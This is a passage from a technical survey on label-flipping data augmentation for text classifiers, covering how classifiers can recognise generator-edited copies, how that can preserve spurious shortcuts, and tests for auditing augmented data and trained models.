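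In a similar test with four smaller open models, restricting length or layout reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% for ordinary responses to 93.0% when the prompt limited responses to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it required plain text. Telling a generator to match the original's length would therefore not make its writing anonymous.

Studies seem to disagree about whether paraphrasing hides the source. When another language model paraphrased the five chatbots' responses, Sun and colleagues could still identify the chatbot 91.4% of the time. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified which of seven models had written passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy before paraphrasing but only 53.1% after it. When a model rewrote the passages in the style of company filings, accuracy fell to 29.0%. In *Is AI Catching Up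 to Human Expression?* (2026), a detector caught 95% of AI-written texts, but only 34% after the paraphrasing tool QuillBot reworded them.

The difference probably lies in the training data. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the paraphrased responses, whereas Armstrong's was trained only on unparaphrased passages. When Armstrong added examples of each kind of rewriting to the training data, a classifier of a slightly different type was right at least 99.3% of the time. So rewriting changes the signs of a model's authorship but doesn't erase them. A classifier trained on an augmented set is like the ones trained on rewritten text, because its training data includes the generator's copies.

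Telling generated text from human text was even easier, and Armstrong's classifier did it almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. But the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the classifier could have relied on the difference in document type.

Shan and colleagues found that a simple classifier using 14 measures of style was worse at detecting human text that models had edited than text that models had generated in full. It scored 0.80 on edited text and 0.97 on generated text, where the score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, and guessing gives 0.5. EditLens, a neural network that other researchers designed to detect AI editing, scored 0.97 even on edited text. Simple measures of style may therefore miss signs of model editing that a pretrained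 network can learn.

Larger edits by a model are easier to detect. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested a training-free detector on 936 human drafts. By the same measure, it separated the unedited drafts from fully generated texts with a score of 0.935. The score fell to 0.881 after a model had changed 20% to 40% of each draft, and to 0.777 after it had changed 60% to 80%, so heavily edited drafts looked much more like generated text. This raises concern about generators such as ChatGPT, which changed almost five times as many words as crowdworkers when it edited sexist posts. However, none of these detection studies used label-flipping edits, and an NLI hypothesis of eight or nine words gives a classifier much less text to use.

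A trained classifier can also reveal that its training data included generated text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, describe an audit that needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. The auditor collects real texts for the same task and has a language model write synthetic ones.
2. The auditor trains some reference classifiers on real texts alone and others on data that include synthetic texts.
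3. Each reference classifier receives the same set of test texts. The auditor records the average probability it gives to the correct labels, and picks the threshold that best separates the two groups.
4. The classifier under investigation receives the same texts. If they are synthetic and its average probability exceeds the threshold, the auditor concludes that it trained on synthetic data.

With 200 test texts, this kind of audit was right 86.8% of the time on average across film reviews, news topics and spam, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues argue that it works because classifiers learn patterns that link synthetic text to the labels, and so become more confident about other synthetic text. Those patterns could be artifacts, or they could equally be plain, stereotyped expressions of the intended feature, such as reviews that call a film wonderful in every sentence.

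### Labels that phrasing or length gives away

The clearest evidence that a generator's phrasing can reveal a label comes from texts that models wrote from scratch. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's premises, following the instructions originally given to crowdworkers. BERT classifiers trained on these hypotheses without the premises predicted the correct label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the crowdworkers' hypotheses.

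The labels of model-written hypotheses are predictable mainly because each model reuses the same words and phrases. GPT-4 often made a hypothesis false by saying that people were swimming. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its training set of 133,629 pairs, and 92% of its hypotheses with the word "swimming" are contradictions. Mistral often began true hypotheses with "There", and 99% of its examples with that word are entailments. Simple classifiers given only the ten most informative words were right more than 60% of the time on each model's hypotheses, but did barely better than guessing on those written by crowdworkers.

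The prompt also introduced an artifact. The word "Someone" occurs about 4,000 times in Llama's hypotheses, virtually always with the neutral label, and it appeared in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis. A prompt for label-flipping edits that includes one worked example per direction could similarly introduce words that indicate the direction of the edit.

An edited copy should contain fewer artifacts than a new text, because most of its words come from the original. Which sentence is edited also matters. Román Jaimes's generator rewrites only the premise, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses gains nothing from the edits. But any phrases the generator overuses would appear in the premises, where a hypothesis-only test cannot detect them.

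Length can also reveal the label in datasets for detecting hallucinations, which here means answers that the source document doesn't support. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, each with one faithful and one hallucinated answer. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer has at least 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. A rule that uses only length, calling every answer of 28 words or more a hallucination, would be right at least 75% of the time. Whether an answer contains a number is a much weaker clue (71.1% against 66.9%).

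These pairs resemble counterfactual pairs because both answers share a question and a document, but this shared context did not make their lengths match. Like the NLI hypotheses, the answers are separate texts rather than edits of one another, so they provide little evidence about how much length differs between the two directions of a label-flipping edit.

A difference in length isn't always an artifact. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) labelled answers that the model Mistral gave to ordinary questions, without being asked for wrong answers. The incorrect ones tended to be longer, and simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate hallucination detection methods. If models do tend to write more when they are wrong, length is a real though fallible sign of error in their answers. It would become an artifact if a dataset's makers exaggerated the difference, for instance by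 asking a generator to write convincing false answers and copying the true ones from the document.

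## When a classifier recognises the edit instead of the intended feature

A classifier that can tell originals from edited copies could keep using the old shortcut even when developers add copies in both directions, as the earlier "horror" example suggested. This follows from simple arithmetic, but no published study appears to have isolated the effect in label-flipping edits of text. The available evidence comes from related cases, such as fake news detectors and image classifiers.

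### How a source cue preserves the shortcut

Suppose a training set of film reviews is half positive and half negative. Half the reviews contain "horror" and the other half contain "romantic", and each word appears with its usual label 90% of the time. A generator then writes a copy of every review that reverses the opinion but keeps the genre word.

| Reviews containing | Negative share, originals | Negative share, copies | Negative share, augmented set |
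|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| "romantic" | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Over the whole augmented set, the genre word has no predictive value. But a classifier can still be right 90% of the time, without using the reviewer's opinion, by applying the genre rule to the originals and the opposite rule to the copies.

The classifier doesn't need to recognise every copy. Let *p* be the share of originals in which the shortcut gives the right label, and *q* the share of texts whose source the classifier recognises, assumed equal for originals and copies. The classifier is right if it recognises the source and the shortcut holds. It is also right if it mistakes the source and the shortcut fails, because the two errors cancel:

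accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.95, the accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. If the classifier can only guess the source, the accuracy is 50% however strong the shortcut is. The gain therefore requires both a strong shortcut and recognisable copies.

Held-out data wouldn't expose the problem if developers made its copies in the same way, because the classifier would score 86% there too. On real text, where every review is an original, the classifier uses the shortcut for all but the few reviews it misclassifies as copies. It will do well on another collection in which horror films get poor reviews, but no better than guessing where genre is unrelated to opinion. It might also reverse the shortcut for a real review polished with the same generator.

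A real classifier would use the opinion as well, so it matters how much weight the shortcut keeps. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for this. They assume that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. An ideal classifier's log-odds for a label are then the sum of a term for the content and a term for the shortcut *s* alone:

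λ(*s*) = log [*P*(*s* | label) / *P*(*s* | other label)].

In the originals, λ for "horror" and the negative label is log 9, or about 2.2, which means that the word multiplies the odds of a negative label by nine. λ is zero across the augmented set, but for a classifier that can tell originals from edited copies, it is 2.2 in the originals and −2.2 in the copies. If the classifier identifies the source correctly 95% of the time, the word still multiplies the odds by 0.86/0.14, or about six, in a text that it takes for an original. A strongly worded opinion would outweigh that, but the genre could decide the predicted label of a lukewarm review.

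Checks that only count labels do not detect this problem. Román Jaimes paired NLI examples with copies edited by gpt-5-mini and found that, for each of the main suspicious phrases, exactly 50% of the paired examples were contradictions. One of these phrases was "nobody has". All the original examples containing it were contradictions, so none of the edited copies could be. A classifier that recognised gpt-5-mini's premises could therefore label all of these examples correctly from the phrase and whether gpt-5-mini wrote the premise.

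### Why a word-count model cannot do this

In a linear word-count model, a word pushes the score in the same direction in every text. Let *h* and *r* be the weights of "horror" and "romantic", and let *o* and *c* be the total weights of the words that mark originals and copies. A score above zero means negative. To follow the genre rule in originals and reverse it in copies, the model needs

- *h* + *o* > 0 and *r* + *c* > 0,
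- *h* + *c* < 0 and *r* + *o* < 0.

The first line implies that *h* + *r* + *o* + *c* is above zero, and the second that it is below zero. No set of weights can satisfy both. A linear model could get three of the four groups right, for an accuracy of 70%, but the usual training methods wouldn't find those weights. Neither the genre word nor the source correlates with the label by itself, so both get a weight of zero.

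A neural network has hidden units between the input words and the output. If one of these units activates only when "horror" and the generator's phrasing occur together, the network can give "horror" opposite effects depending on whether that phrasing is present.

Kaushik and colleagues found that words such as "horror" and "romantic" lost their weight in a linear classifier once they added human revisions to the training data. This confirms that the revisions balanced the words, but it leaves open whether a neural network trained on the same reviews had stopped using them.

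### The cross-tests on human revisions

The drop in accuracy that Kaushik and colleagues found between original reviews and crowdworkers' revisions varied greatly between classifiers. Each training set had 1,707 reviews and each test set had 488. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revisions | Trained on revisions, tested on originals | Trained on revisions, tested on revisions |
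|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (linear) | 80.0 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Naïve Bayes (word counts) | 74.9 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 88.7 |
| Bi-LSTM (small neural network) | 79.3 | 55.7 | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 82.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

BERT lost far less accuracy than the linear model on the unfamiliar kind of review. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) interprets the poor results on revisions as a sign that classifiers rely heavily on biases in the original data, such as genre. This is plausible because genre words point to the wrong label after the edit.

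But the drop would also occur if the revisions merely expressed opinions differently from the originals. One worker changed a film's "fantastic" world to one that is "supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around words of praise to suggest sarcasm. A classifier that counts "fantastic" as praise will misclassify such a review even if it uses no shortcut. In every row, the classifier trained on revisions also did better on revisions than the one trained on originals did on originals. The workers may have expressed opinions more uniformly than ordinary reviewers do, and a classifier trained on a narrow range of expressions will make more errors on ordinary reviews.

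Unfamiliar wording should push accuracy towards 50%, while misleading cues can push it below 50%. Naïve Bayes trained on 19,000 originals classified only 42.8% of the revisions correctly, a shortfall from 50% about three times the typical chance variation. But opinion words like "fantastic" that the workers left in place could mislead it just as genre words do.

The NLI results allow a cleaner separation. Here BERT trained on about 1,670 original pairs or about 3,330 pairs revised by crowdworkers.

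| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |

BERT trained on revised hypotheses did better on the original pairs than on pairs with revised hypotheses. The revised hypotheses may therefore be harder, which would explain part of the drop from 72.2% to 59.5% without shortcuts or unfamiliar wording.

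The clearest evidence of shortcut use comes from a Bi-LSTM that received only the hypotheses. After training on all of SNLI, it classified 69.0% of the original pairs correctly but only 15.4% of the pairs with revised premises, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.6%. The hypotheses in those pairs were unchanged, so the classifier saw no edited text. It failed because the cues it had learned to use in the hypotheses still matched the old labels.

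The accuracy on the revised pairs is almost exactly what one would expect. Each original hypothesis reappears with two new premises, one for each of the other labels. The classifier gets both revised pairs wrong if it was right about the original, and gets one of them right if it was wrong. Since it was right about 69% of the original pairs, its expected accuracy on the revised ones is (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5%. As this calculation assumes, the human edits kept the shortcut and changed the label that goes with it.

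However, exploiting the change is harder with three labels. If a classifier can detect that a pair is a copy, the hypothesis mainly helps it avoid one label. Choosing one of the other two would be right (1 + 0.69)/4 of the time, or 42%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Can a classifier tell the two apart?

Kaushik and colleagues themselves raised the concern that their classifiers might distinguish originals from revisions and treat them differently, which would make the classifiers more sensitive to the source of a text. To find out whether this was possible, they trained classifiers to identify the source.

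BERT distinguished original film reviews from human revisions 77.3% of the time, and the two word-count models scored 67% to 69%, where guessing gives 50%. In the NLI data, two-thirds of the examples were revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, which means it could hardly recognise those edits. The researchers didn't test whether the sentiment classifiers treated original and revised reviews differently.

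With 77.3% recognition, a shortcut that holds in 90% of originals would give an accuracy of 72%, but the shortcuts in these reviews are probably much weaker. The researchers also deleted the passages that the workers had edited from the training reviews, leaving text that should be compatible with either opinion. The two word-count models and the Bi-LSTM trained on this text classified 58% to 60% of intact original reviews correctly, while ELMo and BERT were near 50%. If *p* is 0.6, perfect recognition gives an accuracy of only 60%, and 77.3% recognition gives 55%. Recognising these human edits would therefore improve accuracy only slightly, though a larger training set might reveal stronger shortcuts. Copies edited by language models tend to be easier to recognise, which raises *q* but not *p*.

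A high recognition rate doesn't always reflect writing style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined a Russian corpus whose human texts came from online platforms and whose machine texts came from generation services. In the median test, the platform or service alone was enough to separate the two kinds perfectly. A classifier using 22 style features did almost as well, but it relied partly on traces of the collection process. For example, repeating sentences pushed its decision towards "human", because only the human texts in the training data contained repeats. Label-flipped copies share most of their text with the originals, which removes many such differences, but a generator may still remove leftovers from web pages. The derivation holds whether the classifier uses a trace like this or style.

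Classifiers can also learn the source of their data without being trained to. *When More is Less* (2023) studied networks that diagnose diseases from chest X-rays. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the networks' internal values with near-perfect accuracy, even for hospitals absent from the training data. The closest result for text is from *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), in which a translation model learned to state the original language of its training sentences and was right for 83% of them. But the model was explicitly trained to give this answer, so the result shows only that a text model can learn the source, not that it does so without such training.

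### Detectors that treat machine style as the label

In fake news detection, a text's source can predict its label directly. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT write false celebrity stories from the titles and descriptions of existing fake ones. They trained detectors on these stories and on true and false articles written by people, so machine-written text appeared only in the fake class, as in one-sided augmentation.

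The largest RoBERTa detector recognised 99.9% of the false stories written by ChatGPT and 78.0% of those written by people. But it labelled only 24.2% of true stories as real when ChatGPT had paraphrased them. Nine other detectors got between 31% and 58% of these paraphrases right. Two of the researchers compared a sample of the paraphrases with the originals and found no significant difference in readability or credibility, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the errors. When the training data also included true paraphrases, RoBERTa's accuracy on such stories rose to 90.7%. Its accuracy on people's false stories also rose, to 84.5%, which suggests that relying on machine style had kept it from learning some of what it should have.

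In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) varied the share of real and fake training articles written by ChatGPT. When all the real news was machine-written and all the fake news was human-written, RoBERTa detected only 4.4% of machine-written fake news. It had learned almost the reverse of the bias in the earlier experiment. Making a third of the fake training articles machine-written raised detection to 98.0%. When half the real news was machine-written and all the fake news was human-written, RoBERTa detected 20.4% of machine-written fake news. With the same mix of real news but entirely machine-written fake news, it detected only 26.2% of human-written fake news.

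Even when people wrote all the real news in the training data and machines wrote much of the fake news, the detector didn't rely on the source alone. It still labelled ChatGPT's true stories real more often than its false ones, so it must have learned something about truthfulness, or at least about another difference between true paraphrases and invented stories.

These experiments show that text classifiers learn a generator's style when that style predicts the label. They don't show the reversal in the derivation, where the style predicts nothing by itself and is useful only in combination with a shortcut. ChatGPT also wrote or paraphrased whole articles in these experiments, rather than making small edits to flip a label.

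There seems to be no comparable test for abuse detectors. *PersonaHate* offers indirect reassurance, since detectors trained on posts written by language models did well on four outside hate speech benchmarks. A detector that had mainly learned machine style should have done badly on posts written by people. But the training posts weren't edited copies of real ones, and good results don't rule out some reliance on style.

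### The same mechanism in images

The experiment closest to the derivation, in *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023), uses animal photographs in which the background predicts the class. For example, waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. A common remedy is to generate the missing combinations. But if most of the generated pictures of water contain landbirds, a network can learn to label synthetic water scenes as landbirds and real ones as waterbirds.

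They prove that no amount of synthetic data can remove this kind of link. In a biased dataset, the label always depends on the combination of background and source, because adding synthetic pictures doesn't change the real ones, and among those the background still predicts the class. The same applies to text. A network can use the link only if it can detect a difference between real and synthetic pictures, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it will.

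The researchers measured the damage on the combination of class and background where a network did worst. The table gives accuracy on real photographs, averaged over several strengths of bias. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made the synthetic pictures from short prompts.

| Training | Worst combination | Average of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Real pictures mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
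| Real pictures mixed with synthetic ones that fill the gaps | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real pictures first, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic pictures first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Synthetic pictures helped in every case, so recognising the source did not cancel the benefit of augmentation. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the last method's advantage to its separate stages, which never mix the two sources. However, training on real pictures first also keeps them apart, and its worst result was no better than that of the best mixture. Part of the advantage may therefore come from finishing with real pictures, which resemble the test data. The networks trained on mixtures also did poorly on some combinations in synthetic pictures, as expected if they had learned opposite rules for the two sources. Confirming this would require knowing whether the difficult combinations were opposite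 ones, such as waterbirds on land in real pictures and on water in synthetic ones.

Mixing real and synthetic data can work well when there is plenty of real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes disease classifiers trained on real scans and 40,000 synthetic ones, balanced by sex and age. With only 500 real scans, adding the synthetic ones made the classifiers worse. With about 20,000 or more real scans, classifiers trained on the mixture did better on average than those trained on all 58,499 real scans alone. Neither image study edited existing pictures to flip their labels.

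### Evidence that the harm is small

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated text to strengthen a known shortcut but found no consistent evidence that it did. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MNLI to write new NLI examples, and trained another copy of the same model as a classifier. The classifier trained first on up to 391,722 human-written MNLI examples, then on 18,020 to 73,080 generated ones. Comparison runs used more MNLI examples in the second stage instead. They tested the classifiers on HANS, the challenge set of high-overlap pairs.

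The researchers predicted that generated data would raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. This pattern was clear only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI examples. The classifier that started with the full set also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with training. In most settings, additional human-written examples raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than generated ones did.

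As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples so that a hypothesis took all its words from the premise if and only if it was entailed. Training on this set reduced accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, so the test can detect a strengthened shortcut. In the unselected data, the shortcut was only slightly stronger than in MNLI. Hypotheses made up entirely of the premise's words were about twice as common as in MNLI, but 92% of them were entailments, compared with 90%.

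This is useful evidence about one shortcut in freely generated text, but the experiment can't show whether a classifier recognises edits. Llama wrote new examples instead of flipping the labels of old ones, so word overlap pointed to entailment in both the human and the generated data. A classifier would gain nothing by using the shortcut differently in each. The two kinds of data were also used in separate stages, and the researchers didn't test mixing them, which they note is a common alternative.

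Copies often improve results on outside data, and these results bear more directly on the derivation. The copies would not reduce a classifier's reliance on the shortcut in real text if it recognised every copy and used the shortcut fully on everything else. Sen and colleagues found that human edits improved sentiment, sexism and hate speech classifiers on data from other sources, while results on the original sources were mixed. One would expect this pattern if the edits had weakened shortcuts. Dixit and colleagues report that GPT-3's edits with retrieved words also improved results on outside and challenging NLI tests.

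*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares loose edits with minimal ones. A language model rewrote film reviews freely while keeping their main concepts, and these copies were more useful for training sentiment classifiers than minimal edits. Looser rewriting should make copies easier to recognise, so recognition can't have been the dominant influence. It may still have reduced the gains, and the greater variety of the loose copies may have compensated for it.

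### Separating recognition from other causes

Wrong labels or a narrow range of edits can also cause poor results after training on generated copies. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* attributes the limited benefit of human edits to their narrow range. An older experiment shows why accuracy alone cannot establish whether a classifier has learned to recognise the edit. In their later study of why augmentation works, Kaushik and colleagues used four programs that predate prompted language models to flip the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the results with human edits, keeping the amount of training data the same. The table gives accuracy on Amazon reviews.

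| Training data | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Originals and human edits | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Originals and program edits (range over four programs) | 62.9–74.3% | 61.8–78.4% |

BERT and the linear classifier both did worse with the programs' edits than without them. BERT may have learned to recognise the edits, but this cannot explain the linear classifier's results, because a linear classifier cannot follow a shortcut in the originals while reversing it in the edited copies. Something else must have harmed it, such as wrong labels, garbled text or narrow edits, and the same cause could also explain BERT's results.

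It is more informative to change only the shortcut and see how the prediction changes. One could replace "horror" with "romantic" in held-out originals and, separately, in held-out copies. The possible causes lead to different patterns of change in the predictions.

| Cause | Effect of the swap in originals | Effect of the swap in copies | Effect of changing the opinion in originals |
|---|---|---|---|
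| The classifier recognises copies | Follows the shortcut | Goes the opposite way | Normal |
| Many copies have wrong labels | Little or none | Little or none | Too weak |
| The edits are too narrow | Little or none | Little or none | Too weak for kinds of wording that editors left alone |
| Too few originals have copies | Follows the shortcut | Follows the shortcut | Normal |

The same swap moves predictions in opposite directions only when the classifier recognises the edit. This reversal would still be visible if other causes were also present, as when a classifier trained on some wrong labels also recognises edited copies.

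Matton and colleagues use a similar measurement to help remove shortcuts from a trained classifier. They first estimate how strong each shortcut is by having a language model change it and averaging the shift in the log-odds. In the example with genre words, full recognition of the edit would produce a shift of about 4.4 in originals and −4.4 in copies. An equal mixture would average zero, the same as a classifier without the shortcut, so the two groups need to be measured separately.

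Letting a language model make the swap could also invalidate the test. If the model polished an original while changing the genre word, the classifier might label the result a copy and reverse the shortcut. Replacing only that word, by hand or with a simple program, avoids this. Matton and colleagues face a related problem because one of their methods assumes that differences in length, fluency or phrasing affect all the edited versions equally.

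Recognising edits isn't always harmful. Machine translation researchers sometimes tag synthetic sentences, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) explains that the tag helps a model to distinguish noisy data and avoid overfitting to it. Recognition could help in a similar way when edits often fail to flip the label, as Polyjuice's and Flan-T5's edits of sexist and hateful posts did. A classifier that recognised those edits could learn a separate rule for them and leave its rule for real posts intact, whereas one that couldn't would learn its rule for real posts partly from wrong labels. A classifier can therefore be accurate on real text and still recognise edits.

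## Testing augmented data and trained classifiers for new cues

Overall accuracy can't show whether a classifier has learned a new cue, so an audit needs more specific tests. Counts, partial-input tests and source classifiers can reveal cues in the augmented data. Edits and counterexamples test whether a trained classifier uses those cues. It makes sense to start with the counts, which take almost no effort.

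| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and length counts | Originals and copies, separated by target label | Words and lengths whose link with a label has changed | Word order, sentence rhythm and combinations of cues |
| Partial input | One part of each text, with its label | How well that part alone predicts the label | Cues that need both parts |
| Source classifier | Originals and copies, marked as such | How recognisable the copies are | Whether a classifier uses the difference |
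| Label-preserving edits | A trained classifier, and texts before and after an edit | The shift in its predictions | Other changes that the same edit made |
| Counterexamples | A trained classifier, and texts in which the cue points to the wrong label | Accuracy on those texts | Cues that nobody suspected |

### Counting words and lengths

For each word, the tester compares the *z*-statistic in the original data with the one in the augmented set, and counts how often the generator inserted or deleted the word for each target label. The tester also needs to check average length in the same way.

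A word can have a high *z* but be too rare to matter. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* uses a simpler method, which lists the words that appear with the same label at least 80% of the time and ranks them by frequency. In hypotheses that Mistral 7B wrote from scratch, "not" occurs about 8,000 times, and 94% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. A similar list for label-flipping edits, with a column for each direction of label change, would fill the gap in the evidence on negation.

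### Hiding part of the input

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that an NLI label should depend on both sentences. If a classifier can predict the label from the hypothesis alone, the data must contain an unintended clue. The test has four steps, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out as follows:

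1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

A low score from a hypothesis-only classifier doesn't show that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues made three copies of each SNLI example, one per label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't do better than chance on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can label every example correctly. Label-flipping edits to the premise cause a similar problem. Román Jaimes's generator rewrites only the premise, so the unchanged hypothesis appears once with the old label and once with the new one. A hypothesis-only classifier can't distinguish these two examples, whatever cues the new premises contain. Testers should therefore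 train the classifier on only the sentence the generator edited.

Even testing each sentence separately can miss cues that depend on both. In a second artificial dataset, the researchers put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each word occurred equally often with all three labels, but the two together always identified the label. A shortcut that reverses in edited copies works in much the same way, because the suspicious phrase in the hypothesis predicts the label only in combination with the generator's style in the premise.

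Real data contain such combinations too. On ordinary SNLI, a BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only errors. Given the noun "camera", for instance, the classifier correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in these captions tend to smile.

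For tasks with a single text, the tester can hide everything except one feature. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measure how much such a feature helps a network predict the label. They use the score that Sen and colleagues gave to individual hate speech copies, but they show the network only the feature and average the score over the dataset. Complete SNLI pairs contained 0.969 bits of usable information about the label, and the words shared by premise and hypothesis contained 0.289 bits, or about 30% of that. In a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563 of 0.649 bits. Zhang and colleagues regard that figure as partly desirable because a detector should react to profanity, so the score alone doesn't show whether a feature is legitimate. Comparing a feature's score before and after augmentation would show whether the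 edits had made the feature more informative.

A high score from only part of the input can also mislead. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI and found that it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then picked examples that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and one of them rewrote 300 SNLI premises by hand to change the correct label. A classifier that relied only on the hypothesis would have got nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% right, although its accuracy fell to 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. It had evidently learned to use the premise, even though it could have done fairly well on SNLI without it.

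### Telling originals from copies

The source test trains a classifier to separate originals from copies. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) examines the statistical basis for this kind of test in general form. If two samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can reliably beat guessing on examples it hasn't seen. With 400 held-out texts, half of them copies, chance typically moves the accuracy 2.5 points above or below 50%, so 60% would be strong evidence of a difference.

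An original and its copy should both go into the training half or both into the test half. Otherwise, a classifier that remembers a review's plot from training might call the copy an original, which would hide a real difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method has to set some of the data aside for testing and that accuracy is a coarse measure, so the test can miss differences in small datasets.

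The results of Shan and colleagues suggest that simple style statistics are a poor substitute for a neural network here. *MixDetect* (2026) separates human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts with a macro F1 of 0.916. An auditor should therefore expect copies of long texts to be recognisable to some degree. The degree matters more than whether the test passes, because it is the *q* in the earlier formula for the accuracy a classifier could reach by reversing a shortcut in the copies.

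If a classifier trained to tell generated data from real data scores near chance, that is evidence of few artifacts only if the classifier was capable of detecting them. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) used a generative model to change the patient's race in medical images, then trained a network to tell the edited images from real ones. The network did no better than guessing, which the paper treats as strong evidence that the edits left no artifacts. A larger network or more training images might still reveal some. One way to test the network's sensitivity is to add a faint, known mark to some images and see whether the network detects it.

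### UNMASK

The tests so far look for cues that someone has thought of, or detect a difference without naming it. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, has a language model suggest the cues and then tests whether a trained classifier depends on them. For NLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it suggests up to five superficial patterns and writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One such rule is true if the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise.
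2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 suggestions remained.
3. A statistical test keeps the rules that raise the odds of some label by at least half, with a correction for the number of tests. The link must then appear again in examples that the first round didn't use. The system ranks the surviving rules by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.
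4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program runs the rule again to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without being told the intended answer. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
5. The classifier under test receives both versions. UNMASK counts a cue as used if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

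The table shows the ten cues. The shift is the change in BERT's probability for the associated label, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Shift | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
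| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis much longer than premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
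| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The verdicts were the same in all three training runs, with nine cues confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it. That conclusion is sound, but the row is weak evidence for it. The test used only 27 examples, and BERT's average shift of 7.4 points was well above the three-point threshold. The researchers themselves calculate that a test of that size would detect an effect like this only about a third of the time.

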